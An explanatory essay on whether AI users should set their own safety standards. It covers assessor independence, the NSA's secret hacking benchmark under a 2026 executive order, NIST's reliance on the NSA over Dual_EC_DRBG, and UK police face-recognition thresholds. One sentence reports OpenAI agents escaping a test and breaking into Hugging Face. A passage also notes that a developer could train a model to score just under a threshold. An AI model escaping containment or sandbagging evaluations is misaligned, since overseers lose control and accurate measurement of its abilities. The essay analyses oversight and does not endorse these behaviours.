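# Should the users of an AI system also set its safety standards?

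## What does it mean for users to set the safety standards?

Police forces, hospitals, armed forces and intelligence agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) systems in their daily work, and some also help decide whether those systems are safe enough. Hospital staff know far more than an outside inspector about what happens on their wards at night. But the hospital may have spent two years and a good part of its budget fitting the system into its work, and a strict standard could force it to stop using the system. Whether the knowledge outweighs the loss of independence depends on the kind of organisation, who gets hurt when the system fails, and which part of the standard the organisation controls.

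### Developers, users and third parties

The developer is the organisation that builds an AI system. The user is the organisation that deploys the system and relies on it. In a hospital, for example, the user is the hospital itself, not the nurse who reads the screen. Third parties are people the system can harm who neither build it nor choose to use it.

When a hospital buys software to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, the software company is the developer and the hospital is the user. The patients are third parties, since they may choose the hospital but hardly ever choose its software. If a police force runs face-recognition software on camera footage, the third parties are everyone who walks past the camera, including people who merely look like a suspect. An intelligence agency is harder to classify. It may use AI models to find weaknesses in foreign computer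 networks, and the third parties then include the owner of any network that a criminal could break into with the same models. One such agency, the US National Security Agency, also helps set the test of how well AI models can hack.

"Third party" has a different meaning in testing and certification. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary published by two international standards bodies, classifies assessments by who performs them. The provider of a product performs a first-party assessment. Someone with a "user interest" in the product, such as its purchaser, performs a second-party assessment. A third-party assessor must be independent of the provider and have no user interest in the product. Under these definitions, a hospital that tests the sepsis software it uses is not a third-party assessor, even if it is independent of the company that wrote the software.

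Standards that reflect users' interests can still be strict. ISO/IEC count consumer groups and consumer-protection regulators among the bodies that represent those interests. Buyers want the product to work, so they have good reason to catch a developer who oversells it. The problem arises when a product that works for its user harms someone else.

### The decisions inside a standard

A safety standard is a set of rules on what to test, how to measure it, what result passes and who may grant exceptions. Setting one takes at least six decisions, which different people can make.

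| Decision | What it could mean for the sepsis software |
|---|---|
| What to test | Warnings for adults only, or for children and pregnant women too |
| How to measure it | The share of sepsis cases caught, or the share of alarms that prove right |
| Where the threshold lies | The number of missed cases at which the software fails |
| Who runs the test | The company, the hospital's own staff or an outside laboratory |
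| Who grants waivers | The person who may let a ward switch the software on before testing ends |
| Who sees the results | The hospital's board, the regulator, other hospitals or the patients |

The choice of measure can matter as much as the threshold, which is the test result at which a system passes, fails or falls into a regulated class. The threshold gets most of the attention. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 of a hospital's 1,000 patients have sepsis, and that its warning software raises the alarm for 40 of them and for 190 of the 950 patients without it. The software catches 80 per cent of the cases, but only about 17 per cent of its 230 alarms are right. Its accuracy, meaning the share of all patients it classifies correctly, is also 80 per cent. A broken alarm that never rang would be 95 per cent accurate, so it would pass a standard requiring 90 per cent accuracy, while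 the working software would fail. An organisation that chooses the measure can therefore largely decide what passes, even if an outsider sets the threshold.

Testing bodies already divide these decisions among different people. In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, the "owner" of a testing scheme develops and maintains its rules but need not operate it. "Members" take part in writing, revising or approving the rules, and "participants" only work under them. A hospital could therefore help to write the list of things to test, while a laboratory runs the test and a regulator keeps the power to grant waivers (formal permission to skip a requirement). The hospital could also run a test under somebody else's rules, as a garage does when it inspects cars under government rules. A police force might choose its own threshold but have to publish the results. An intelligence agency might design a test and keep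 the scores secret, while another body decides what happens to a model that scores high.

People who run a safety test may have little influence if someone else decides what to test and how to act on the results. The US National Research Council, in *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993), examined how NASA checked the code that flew its shuttles. The council said a test team's management is independent only if the team decides which parts of the system to examine, which techniques to use, when to do the work and which problems require action. The council also wanted the team to report to the developers and the system's managers at the same time, which prevents anyone from softening the findings before the managers see them.

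### Dependence and conflicts of interest

Dependence is a user's stake in keeping a system that its mission, budget or past investment relies on. A conflict of interest is any private or institutional stake that could sway a judgement meant to serve others. Dependence can therefore create a conflict of interest, but one quite different from the financial kind that most ethics rules address.

If a doctor on the hospital's purchasing committee owns shares in the sepsis company, the remedies are familiar. The doctor can declare the shares, sell them or sit out the vote, or an official can grant a waiver that lets the doctor vote anyway. A police chief who wants to keep the face-recognition software has no shares to declare or sell. The chief earns the same salary whatever happens and may want the software for the good reason that it helps to catch murderers. If everyone with an interest in solving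 crimes had to sit out the vote, the whole force would be excluded. The stake also tends to grow, because a force that has retrained its detectives around the software has more to lose in the third year than in the first.

Unlike the doctor's shares, dependence on a system comes with knowledge of it. The people who have seen a system fail in the most ways are usually those who have used it longest, and they may also find it hardest to give up. A rule that excluded every dependent user would also exclude much of the expertise.

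### Four kinds of independence

Independence is an assessor's freedom from the money, orders and mission of those who gain or lose by the result. ISO/IEC define it more narrowly, as freedom from another's "control or authority". The National Research Council divided it into technical, managerial and financial independence, and NASA lists the same three in its software handbook. For users of AI a slightly different division is more helpful:

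- Independence of money: nobody with a stake in the result can cut the assessor's budget.
- Independence of command: nobody with a stake in the result gives the assessor orders.
- Independence of mission: the assessor's own work does not suffer if the system fails the test.
- Independence of information: the assessor can get the evidence it needs without relying on an interested party's selection, and can publish what it finds.

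An assessor can easily have one kind of independence and lack another. At NASA's Johnson Space Center, the National Research Council found a safety office that reported to the centre's director and took no orders from the Shuttle programme, but got part of its money for checking software from that programme. The office was therefore independent in its chain of command but not in its funding. The council cared about budgets because a programme under pressure can divert the funds, which stops the checking before it is finished.

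The council's own model of good practice looks weaker when the developer and the checker share a mission. In the US Navy's Trident submarine programme, one naval laboratory wrote the software and another checked it, and the council held that this arrangement properly separated management, money and technical work. But both laboratories belonged to a navy that wanted its submarines at sea. A second laboratory can catch the first one's mistakes, though it is less likely to ask whether the navy as a whole has accepted too much risk.

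The US Air Force told the council that independent checking had caught errors that would otherwise have been missed, but that the further a checking team was from daily development, the longer its findings took to reach the people who could use them.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, assesses developers rather than users, but it currently faces the same problem with information. METR states that it has accepted no funding from AI companies, although it does use free access to their models, and it turns down donations from employees of the leading ones. In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) asks for both expertise and independence in an evaluator, and rules out holding equity in the company under evaluation. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration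 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the following month, examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the material could help competitors. METR remained free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. But readers still have to trust much of the reasoning from evidence to conclusion without being able to check it, even though METR was financially independent and had unusually good access.

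Some ties do not fit neatly into any of the four kinds. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported criticism of METR and other evaluators for their personal closeness to AI companies. A lead outside investigator of an incident involving OpenAI is married to a safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. According to METR, the researcher joined after the investigation had ended. AI companies and safety officials answered that the field has always been small and that people from the leading laboratories are well suited to judge its models. The argument for letting users set standards is similar, because the people who know enough to judge a system usually have some connection to it.

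Regulatory capture is the steady shift of regulation away from the public interest and towards a particular interest. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, add that the favoured industry must have intended the shift and worked for it, so a rule that happens to suit a group does not by itself show capture. They refer to industry for convenience and accept that other groups can also capture regulation.

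Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, apply the idea of regulatory capture to organisations that deploy AI as well as to those that develop it. A user that writes its own standard may not need to capture anyone, because the party writing the standard already has an interest in what it says. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists the gap in knowledge between an industry and its regulators among the conditions that make capture more likely, yet that gap is also the main reason for asking users to help.

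### Who suffers when the system fails

An aircraft's crew may die if its software fails, but when a police force's software misidentifies someone, most of the harm falls on the person who is wrongly jailed. The force also wastes hours and may face a lawsuit, and the culprit is still free.

The sociologist Charles Perrow sorted the victims of industrial accidents along these lines in *Normal Accidents* (1984). According to Piccard's *Book Review* (2011), the first group is operators and other workers on the site. The second is people such as passengers, who take part more or less willingly but have no control. The third is bystanders, and the fourth is future generations. An aircrew would count as operators, and the misidentified stranger would be a bystander. Hospital patients fall between passengers and bystanders, because they agreed to the treatment but probably never heard of the software.

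*How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson, 2018) distinguishes three roles: a person can be exposed to a risk, benefit from it or decide about it, and can hold several of these roles at once. The analyst then looks for ethically problematic combinations. A crew with a say over its own autopilot holds all three roles. When a police force sets the threshold for its own AI system, it benefits and decides while strangers carry most of the risk, which makes this an obvious candidate for a problematic combination.

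If the force lowers the threshold, the score at which the software reports a match, it will find more suspects and also more innocent lookalikes. The force feels the full effect of each suspect it misses but only part of the harm from each false match. It therefore has a reason to set the threshold lower than the lookalikes would, even if every officer involved is honest. An aircrew has much less reason to set lax standards for its own autopilot.

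Exposure to the harm is still an imperfect safeguard. Piccard notes Perrow's point that operators work under "production pressures" and may find that they cannot both follow every safety rule and produce enough to keep their jobs. The user is also an organisation, and the people who make its decisions are often not the people who would get hurt. Piccard's review also recounts the physicist Richard Feynman's finding that NASA's managers put the risk of a catastrophic failure of the early Space Shuttle at about one in 100,000 flights or lower, while the engineers and technicians who worked closer to the equipment put it at about one in 100 or one in 200. The managers did not fly on the Shuttle themselves. Anyone who argues that "the user knows the risks best" has to specify which people in the organisation know them and whether those people make the final decision.

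Users differ in how much they know, how heavily they depend on a system, and whether they bear the harm or pass it on. They can also make any number of the six decisions. A police force, for example, may know better than anyone which situations a test should cover but still have a poor claim to grant its own waivers. The question is which of these decisions, if any, a dependent user should make.

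## Why does a US intelligence agency set the test for AI hacking ability?

The US National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications, breaks codes and helps defend the government's most sensitive computer networks. AI models that can find weaknesses in software are useful for both attack and defence. Since June 2026, the agency's director has had the leading say in deciding which models are skilled enough at hacking to need special handling. The NSA therefore both uses these models and judges them. It probably understands hacking better than any other part of the US government.

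### What the order set up

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, 60 days to build a testing system. They had to consult several other officials, including the head of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the civilian agency that writes many US technical standards.

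The system starts with a benchmark, a set of tasks that testers use to score and compare models. The benchmark is classified, and under the order it covers only "advanced cyber capabilities", roughly the ability to find and exploit flaws in computer systems. Officials may have widened the review since. In August they told AI companies that it would also check whether new models could help someone make biological weapons, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026).

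A model that reaches the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", a term the order doesn't otherwise define. The NSA's director makes "such a determination" after consulting CISA, the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser, but the order doesn't make clear what the director determines. Grammatically, the phrase seems to refer to the threshold itself. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, takes it to mean the verdict on each model, as does Defense One in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*. Senator Ted Budd (2026), in a letter to two White House officials, treated the threshold as a joint decision of the three agencies and thought the director decides when to share results with developers and researchers.

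Developers of a covered model can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners". These partners, such as power grid operators or banks, receive the model early so that they can find and fix their own weaknesses. The developer and the government choose them together. The order calls for rules on how the government may use a model during the 30 days but leaves those rules to a separate framework. Section 3 itself does not limit the government to testing.

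The section ends with a disclaimer that it doesn't authorise any mandatory licence, clearance or permit for releasing a model. On paper, then, no benchmark score can block a model's release. The threshold mainly determines which models the government asks to see early.

### How voluntary and how public is the framework?

A White House official said that the framework was complete by its August deadline and that talks on the next steps had begun, according to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026). The framework leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. One executive complained to reporters that these can be just as dangerous as the models the government does review. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that developers could decline to take part, the criteria could be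 too narrow, and the review could be too short to identify the risks.

The government has also pressed companies much harder than the word "voluntary" suggests. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department issued a directive under its export-control powers, and within ninety minutes Anthropic suspended worldwide access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The department first let unnamed trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, then lifted all the controls on 30 June. This account comes from Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which opened a nonprofit's lawsuit over the framework. VandeHei's *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026) reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models and that the NSA occasionally slows unreleased ones. VandeHei compares this to "a secret regulatory regime", but names none of the models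 and gives no reasons for the rejections.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, asked four government bodies for the framework in August and sued them on 1 September. The NSA isn't one of the four. The nonprofit wants the text of the framework, the names of the participants, the criteria for choosing trusted partners and the legal authority for the arrangement. It isn't asking for the classified benchmark or its thresholds. The government has already shared the framework with selected AI companies, but third parties don't know its rules.

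In August a White House official reportedly acknowledged that the framework was unclassified, but said the government didn't have to "broadcast" it. On 30 October the government withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's index of them, which includes a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" dated 31 July. The government withheld that document partly under Exemption 1 of the Freedom of Information Act, which protects classified information. This is hard to reconcile with the official's remark, unless the government considers part of the text classified. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the government refused to release the records despite an agreement the two sides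 had reached in September.

### What the NSA does with the models

The NSA has been using versions of Mythos on an "experimental" basis, according to officials cited in The Philadelphia Inquirer. The agency uses it to test the defences of US military networks and to look for weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Senior NSA officials argued that finding and patching holes in the Pentagon's systems would be far harder without Mythos. One recently departed official said that ending its use would have amounted to "unilateral disarmament".

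Those officials were defending a tool the agency might have lost. The Pentagon, which includes the NSA, had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop limits on military use. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, authorised the NSA to keep using an Anthropic model anyway, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026). In May the two sides were completing a classified contract that would bar using the model on Americans' data.

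The agency's plans for AI go well beyond hacking. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*, reported that it wants AI to help analysts search very large collections of data, and that its cybersecurity chief expects tasks that take days or weeks to go "much faster". Tim Kosiba, the deputy director, told an industry audience, "We want access to all the models." Defense One points out that "access" could mean using a model through a company's service, running a copy inside a government system or testing its security. If the agency wants all three, it is a customer for the models as well as an examiner of them.

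Trump encouraged the NSA both to set the test and to use the models. Three days after the order, he signed a memorandum telling national security agencies to work with industry and make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their staff. The NSA's director, Joshua Rudd, has a further reason to want good hacking tools. In written answers to the Senate Intelligence Committee (2026) before his confirmation, he listed command of US Cyber Command, the military's force for operations in computer networks, among the director's roles.

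The costs of testing AI models are hard to separate from the costs of using them, because intelligence agencies would do both on the same machines. A bigger testing programme therefore also gives the agencies more capacity to run the models they like. In May the White House approved a secret request for $9 billion to buy advanced chips for the agencies, though Congress still had to agree. The administration was also redirecting $800 million to get computing capacity sooner. A shortage of chips had kept the NSA, the CIA and other agencies from testing or using the newest versions of ChatGPT on their classified networks.

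### Which way does the NSA's interest pull?

A police force could lose its face-recognition software under a strict standard. The NSA's threshold, by contrast, governs how developers release a model to others, and nothing in the order would stop the agency from using a model after labelling it.

Early access gives the NSA a reason to label too many models. If it set the threshold low, developers would show it more models weeks before anyone else saw them, and it would have more chances to influence who got access next. The developers would lose time, and hospitals and banks would wait longer for tools that could help protect them. The NSA would have to pay for more tests, but it would also learn more about models it might want.

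But the agency also has reasons to be lenient. During the export-control dispute in June, parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Mythos 5, according to Defense One. An official might well now hesitate to declare a favourite model dangerous, since another department could respond by cutting off access. Developers also submit to the reviews voluntarily. If Anthropic or OpenAI found them too burdensome, it could stop taking part, and the agency would lose its early access and some of its influence over a supplier.

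Attackers and defenders also have different interests in who else gets access to a model. An energy company that receives a strong model early can fix the flaws in its network. If a rival state runs the same software, the fix may remove a flaw that the NSA was using. An agency that only defended networks would want to share the model and its findings widely. The NSA would have to weigh each fix against the loss of intelligence, and the people whose data the flaw exposes have no say in that decision.

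The dispute over AI and encryption in late 2026 shows both sides of the agency. AI companies had told the NSA that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind some codes. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic then paused their research at the NSA's request, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026). Anthropic's research had been paused since October and Google's since November. The NSA was considering further rules, including security clearances for people in the industry who do sensitive work on codes and a requirement that the agency see any important code-breaking result first. It wasn't clear whether these rules would be formally binding or which agency would enforce them.

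A first look would help the NSA warn everyone who relies on a weak code, and also read messages in that code before anyone replaces it. It did warn the public on 2 December, when the agency and several technology companies announced that one or more important protocols were weaker than people had believed, and the NSA issued guidance on moving to stronger ones. VandeHei reports that the warning came sooner than even the companies had expected. In *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*, Wheatley (2026) quotes Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, who still complained that outsiders never know "whether it is the sword or the shield calling the shots".

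This suggests that the NSA is more likely to be too strict with others than too lenient with AI in general. But the evidence is limited. The government hasn't published a list of covered models or any scores, so nobody outside the government can count how often the NSA has been too strict or too lenient.

### The case for a secret test

The best argument for the NSA is that it knows things others can't easily learn. VandeHei calls it the only federal agency with the skill and staff to red-team the top models, which means deliberately attacking them to find out what they can be made to do. Tens of thousands of people work at its headquarters in Fort Meade, Maryland, and some of their best tools have long been highly classified. To judge whether a model can break into a well-defended network, a tester has to know how such a break-in works. If the most effective methods are secret, an outside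 laboratory could give the model a low score because the testers never tried them.

Publishing the test could also do harm. Even Hickok, who opposes the arrangement, accepts that secrecy stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can and can't detect. Realistic test tasks might amount to a collection of working break-in methods. A company that knew the exact questions could also train a model to score just below the threshold while keeping most of its hacking skill.

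Some of those under review accept the government's authority, at least over encryption. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in December that encryption was "a little bit of special case" and that the government was right to decide who sees such work and when. OpenAI sells to the government, so his support carries less weight than a disinterested cryptographer's would. The pause frustrated cryptographers and AI researchers, according to the two people quoted by Geo News, and some foreign researchers faced the prospect of the US classifying their own work and forbidding them to read it.

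Secret knowledge has already helped with another kind of AI test. In 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that maintains the country's nuclear warheads, began to test whether Anthropic's models could help someone build a nuclear weapon. The company placed a model in a top-secret computing environment, where specialists could ask questions that they couldn't safely ask elsewhere. They gave Anthropic a list of signs that separate worrying conversations from harmless ones on topics such as nuclear medicine or power stations. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations automatically. In August 2025 it reported that in a trial on about 300 artificial prompts, the classifier had caught 94.8 per cent of the dangerous ones with no false alarms.

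The NNSA also uses AI, since staff at Lawrence Livermore, one of its weapons laboratories, work with Claude. But a filter that blocks strangers from getting help with bomb design doesn't hinder the laboratory's own designers, and the NNSA gains nothing when outsiders can get such help. It therefore has roughly the same interest as the public in a filter that works, whereas the NSA can benefit from the weaknesses its test is meant to find. The NNSA also supplied knowledge while Anthropic kept control of the release decision. Although the list of signs stayed largely confidential, Anthropic could publish how well the filter worked.

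### What outsiders cannot check

The need to hide test questions doesn't justify hiding everything else. The government could publish the kinds of skill it tests, the number of models it has labelled and the procedure for challenging a label without revealing any exploits. The order doesn't require it to publish any of these. Hickok objects that the order doesn't require an unclassified summary for Congress or give a role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. A small AI company or an academic can't find out where the threshold lies, how the agencies chose it or whether they apply it consistently.

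Hickok compares this with drug approval and car regulation, where officials publish criteria and leave records that courts and journalists can examine later. Protect Democracy adds that the companies and independent evaluators who study AI break-ins can't tell whether the government tests for the failures they have found. It cites the OpenAI agents that escaped a test in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. OpenAI and two outside evaluators published detailed reports within about six weeks, but no one outside the review knows whether the federal test now covers this kind of failure.

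Drug regulators can safely publish their criteria because diseases can't use them to evade treatment, so the comparison with drug regulation supports publishing procedures and results more than publishing the test itself. Hickok's point about foreign buyers is harder to answer. Few governments will trust the NSA to certify AI systems for their use, since many of them are its targets. A secret verdict may be worthless to anyone else as a safety standard, even if it meets the NSA's own needs.

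Secrecy also weakens the checks inside the government. The NSA's director must consult other officials about the threshold, but they can't veto it, and the order has no equivalent of the Pentagon's independent office for testing weapons. If CISA thought the NSA had labelled a model for its own convenience, the public would probably never hear of the disagreement. Congress could hold closed hearings, as it does for other secret programmes, but the order doesn't require anyone to give Congress the information.

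### The civilian centre

The US already had a civilian body that tested AI models. The Commerce Department set it up under President Joe Biden as the AI Safety Institute, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) under Trump, and in autumn 2026 made it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its parent institute, NIST, had agreements with developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI that let the body study major models before and after release. Unlike the NSA, it has an independent mission, because it doesn't spy or break into networks.

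CAISI's other forms of independence look much weaker. The order gives the centre no role, although the three agencies must consult NIST's head, among other officials. Shortly before the order, CAISI announced new agreements to test models and was then told to take the announcement down, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). In June, reports that the White House had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings prompted Budd's letter. Budd wanted the NSA and CAISI to work together and asked the White House to let the centre publish as much as possible.

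By November the centre had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and NIST's head has been filling in. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. The $9 billion chip request for the intelligence agencies is 900 times the centre's annual funding. The two sums pay for different things, but comparing them gives some idea of which institutions the government expects to have the chips.

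Two former officials told the Associated Press, which wrote the ABC News article, that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or tone down its findings to please the technology industry. Others think that closer ties to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Their hope has some basis, because with $10 million and no director the centre can't do much with its independence. But it could lose funding that depends on the president's favour as quickly as it gained it, and its first director of 2026 lasted only days.

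The centre wasn't very open even before June. Its agreements with developers didn't provide for public reporting, according to the Congressional Research Service. Both evaluations that Budd cites concern DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and found weaknesses that suited the US government's message about Chinese AI. A harsh public report on a leading American model would have been much better evidence that the centre could withstand pressure.

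### When NIST relied on the NSA

CAISI's parent institute, NIST, has relied on the NSA's secret knowledge before. In 2006 NIST published a standard with four methods for generating random numbers, which computers need to make secret keys. An attacker who can predict the numbers can also predict the keys. One of the methods, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA. It was much slower than the alternatives, and its security depended on two fixed points on a mathematical curve, P and Q. The standard included both points with no explanation of where they came from.

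The generator keeps a secret number s. To produce output, it multiplies Q by s and releases most of the result. It then multiplies P by s to get its next secret number. Multiplying a point by a number is easy on these curves, but working backwards to find the number is practically impossible. Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed out in August 2007 that whoever chose the points could have picked a number d and set P equal to d times Q. That person could take one block of output, try the 65,536 possibilities for the 16 missing bits and recover s times Q. Multiplying this by d gives s times P, the generator's next secret number, which would let the person predict everything the generator produced from then on.

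Shumow and Ferguson didn't accuse anyone of doing this, and nobody outside the NSA has shown that the agency knows d. NIST left the method in its standard for another six years. In September 2013 the *New York Times* reported that memos leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, appeared to confirm that the agency had built in the weakness on purpose. Within days NIST advised people to stop using the method, and in April 2014 it removed the method from its draft of a new standard. Michael Wertheimer, then the NSA's research director, later called the agency's failure to drop its support for the method after 2007 "regrettable".

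NIST asked its Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, a group of outside advisers, to find out what had gone wrong, and the committee brought in a panel of experts on cryptography and security. In July 2014 they concluded that NIST could keep seeking the NSA's advice, because the agency's expertise was too valuable to lose, but that NIST had to be able to assess that advice and reject it when necessary. They wanted NIST to hire more cryptographers, open its process to academics and companies, and keep better records of how it reached its decisions. They also told NIST to review the legal requirement to consult the NSA and to propose changes wherever it hindered independent work.

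NIST had the final say over Dual_EC_DRBG, but under Executive Order 14409 the NSA's director makes the determination and NIST is one of the bodies to be consulted. The civilian side would again need experts who could tell good advice from bad, which would be hard for a centre with $10 million and an acting director. Outsiders are also worse off than in 2007, when Shumow and Ferguson could find the weakness in Dual_EC_DRBG because NIST had published the whole method, including P and Q. If the NSA's benchmark has a flaw that benefits the NSA, only people with security clearances are in a position to notice it.

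## What happens when police, hospitals and departments judge their own AI?

The NSA's threshold is secret, so nobody outside the government can see whether the agency's own interests affect it. More is known about the British police, who raised the threshold on their national face-recognition system in 2024 and lowered it again the following month. Journalists later obtained documents that explain why. US government departments and hospitals also judge many of the AI systems they use.

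### The face search in the Police National Database

The Police National Database holds intelligence from all 43 police forces in England and Wales and several other agencies. Its face search compares a picture of an unknown person, such as a still from a shop's camera, with about 19 million photographs that police took of people in custody. Forces run around 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the *Summary* (2025) published by the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry.

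The software scores each photograph for its likeness to the picture and returns the best matches above a threshold. A trained operator looks through them and passes any convincing match to an investigator, who should find other evidence before acting on it. The Home Office bought the software from Cognitec, but the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which represents the forces that use the system, ordered the change of threshold.

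The Home Office did commission an independent test. The minister Jones (2025) told Parliament in a written answer, *Police*, that the department did so as "the provider of the system" to help forces check whether they were meeting their legal duties on equality. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's national measurement institute, ran the test. NPL doesn't investigate crimes and loses nothing if a search fails.

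### What the laboratory measured

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test with 401 volunteers, recruited from actors' agencies and the police cadets. NPL added their photographs to about 180,000 real custody photographs, split evenly between men and women and between Asian, Black and white people. It ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the database and 3,914 for people who weren't, so any match in the second group was a mistake.

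With no threshold, the software put the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches, but it also returns somebody when the right person isn't there. The table below turns NPL's percentages into cases per 1,000 searches. A search counts as a false match if it returns at least one wrong person above the threshold.

| Threshold | Suspects missed, per 1,000 in the database | False matches, per 1,000 not in it | False matches when the picture shows a Black woman | False matches when it shows a white woman |
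|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 81 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 26 | 2 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 10 | 27 | 99 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 131 | 385 | 32 |
| 0.70 | 2 | 326 | 716 | 149 |

Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.75 loses three suspects and avoids 195 false matches, or 65 for each suspect lost. The step to 0.80 avoids about 21 false matches per lost suspect, and the step to 0.85 avoids fewer than two. The last step, to 0.90, loses 55 suspects to avoid two false matches. The police can't choose a threshold from NPL's figures alone, because the choice depends on how bad it is to miss a burglar compared with suspecting an innocent person, and on how often the person in the picture is in the database. If most of the people pictured aren't in it, false matches matter more than they appear to in the table.

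At a match threshold of 0.80, the software returned a false match in 5.5 per cent of searches for Black people who weren't in the database, compared with 4.0 per cent for Asian people and 0.04 per cent for white people. The rate was 9.9 per cent for Black women and 0.4 per cent for Black men, so an average for all Black people would not have shown how much more often the software misidentified women. People under 42 also had many more false matches than older people.

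A false match harms someone whose old custody photograph resembles the person in the picture, and who is usually of the same ethnic group and sex. NPL estimated who would be falsely matched if the pictures showed the same mix of people as police arrest. Asian men made up about 7 per cent of the arrests it used, but 27 per cent of the top false matches at a threshold of 0.70. White men made up 69 per cent of the arrests and 29 per cent of the false matches. Raising the threshold reduces false matches for every group, but makes the remaining ones even more lopsided.

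Real searches could have quite different error rates. The volunteers' photographs were mostly sharp and well framed, whereas camera footage is often blurred. The real database is also about a hundred times larger than the one in the test, which gives the software far more chances to find a lookalike.

### Why police raised the threshold and lowered it again

The first signs of bias came before NPL's test. Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the Home Office had tested an updated version of the search in 2022 and found more false matches for women than for men. NPL gave the Home Office its first findings in March 2024, and police chiefs learned of them that September. The NPCC then ordered a threshold high enough to reduce the bias significantly.

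The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56 per cent to 14 per cent. Forces complained that they were getting fewer "investigative leads", and the NPCC reversed the change the following month. In its documents, the NPCC accepted that the higher threshold had greatly reduced the bias by race, age and sex, but said it had badly hurt "operational effectiveness".

The figures that Wilding and Boffey report from the documents only count leads, so they don't show how many of the lost leads pointed to the right person. If NPL's figures held in real police work, and the higher threshold was 0.90, where the test produced no false matches, then all of the 14 matches it produced in every 100 searches would have been correct. The lower threshold would have added only about one more correct match, and the other 41 or so lost leads would have been lookalikes. But a blurred picture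 of the right person scores lower than a sharp one, so the higher threshold may have hidden many more real suspects than this calculation suggests. To find out, the police would have had to follow up leads at both thresholds and count how many proved right.

There is a reasonable case for a low threshold. A false match does little harm if the operator rejects it after a minute's look, but the operator never sees a suspect who scores below the threshold. The Home Office used this argument to defend the system, pointing out that a trained user and an investigator must both examine every possible match. The argument therefore depends on how carefully they examine the matches, which NPL didn't test.

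The Home Office and the NPCC refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use. According to the department's own summary, the software finds a person who is in the database more than 99 per cent of the time at the setting police use. In NPL's test, the figure was 97.4 per cent at a threshold of 0.85 and 99.0 per cent at 0.80. If the department was using the same results, the police threshold was probably around 0.80 or lower. At 0.80, about one search in ten for a Black woman who isn't in the database returns the wrong person, and the rate is higher at lower thresholds.

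### What has happened since

In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, said it had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police, and called this disappointing. Ministers had known since October 2024, as Jones (2026) told Parliament in *Police*. The association of elected officials who oversee local forces also complained that police had put the technology into use without adequate safeguards (APCC, 2025).

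Better software could remove much of the conflict between catching suspects and protecting lookalikes. In Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, Cognitec says that the police were running version 5.5 when the current one was 5.9, and that its upgrades had greatly reduced the bias. Cognitec has an interest in defending its product, but NPL also tested a replacement from another company, Idemia. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* reports that, over a range of thresholds, Idemia's software found every person in the database and made no false matches for any group. The Home Office bought the replacement and planned to try it in police work in early 2026.

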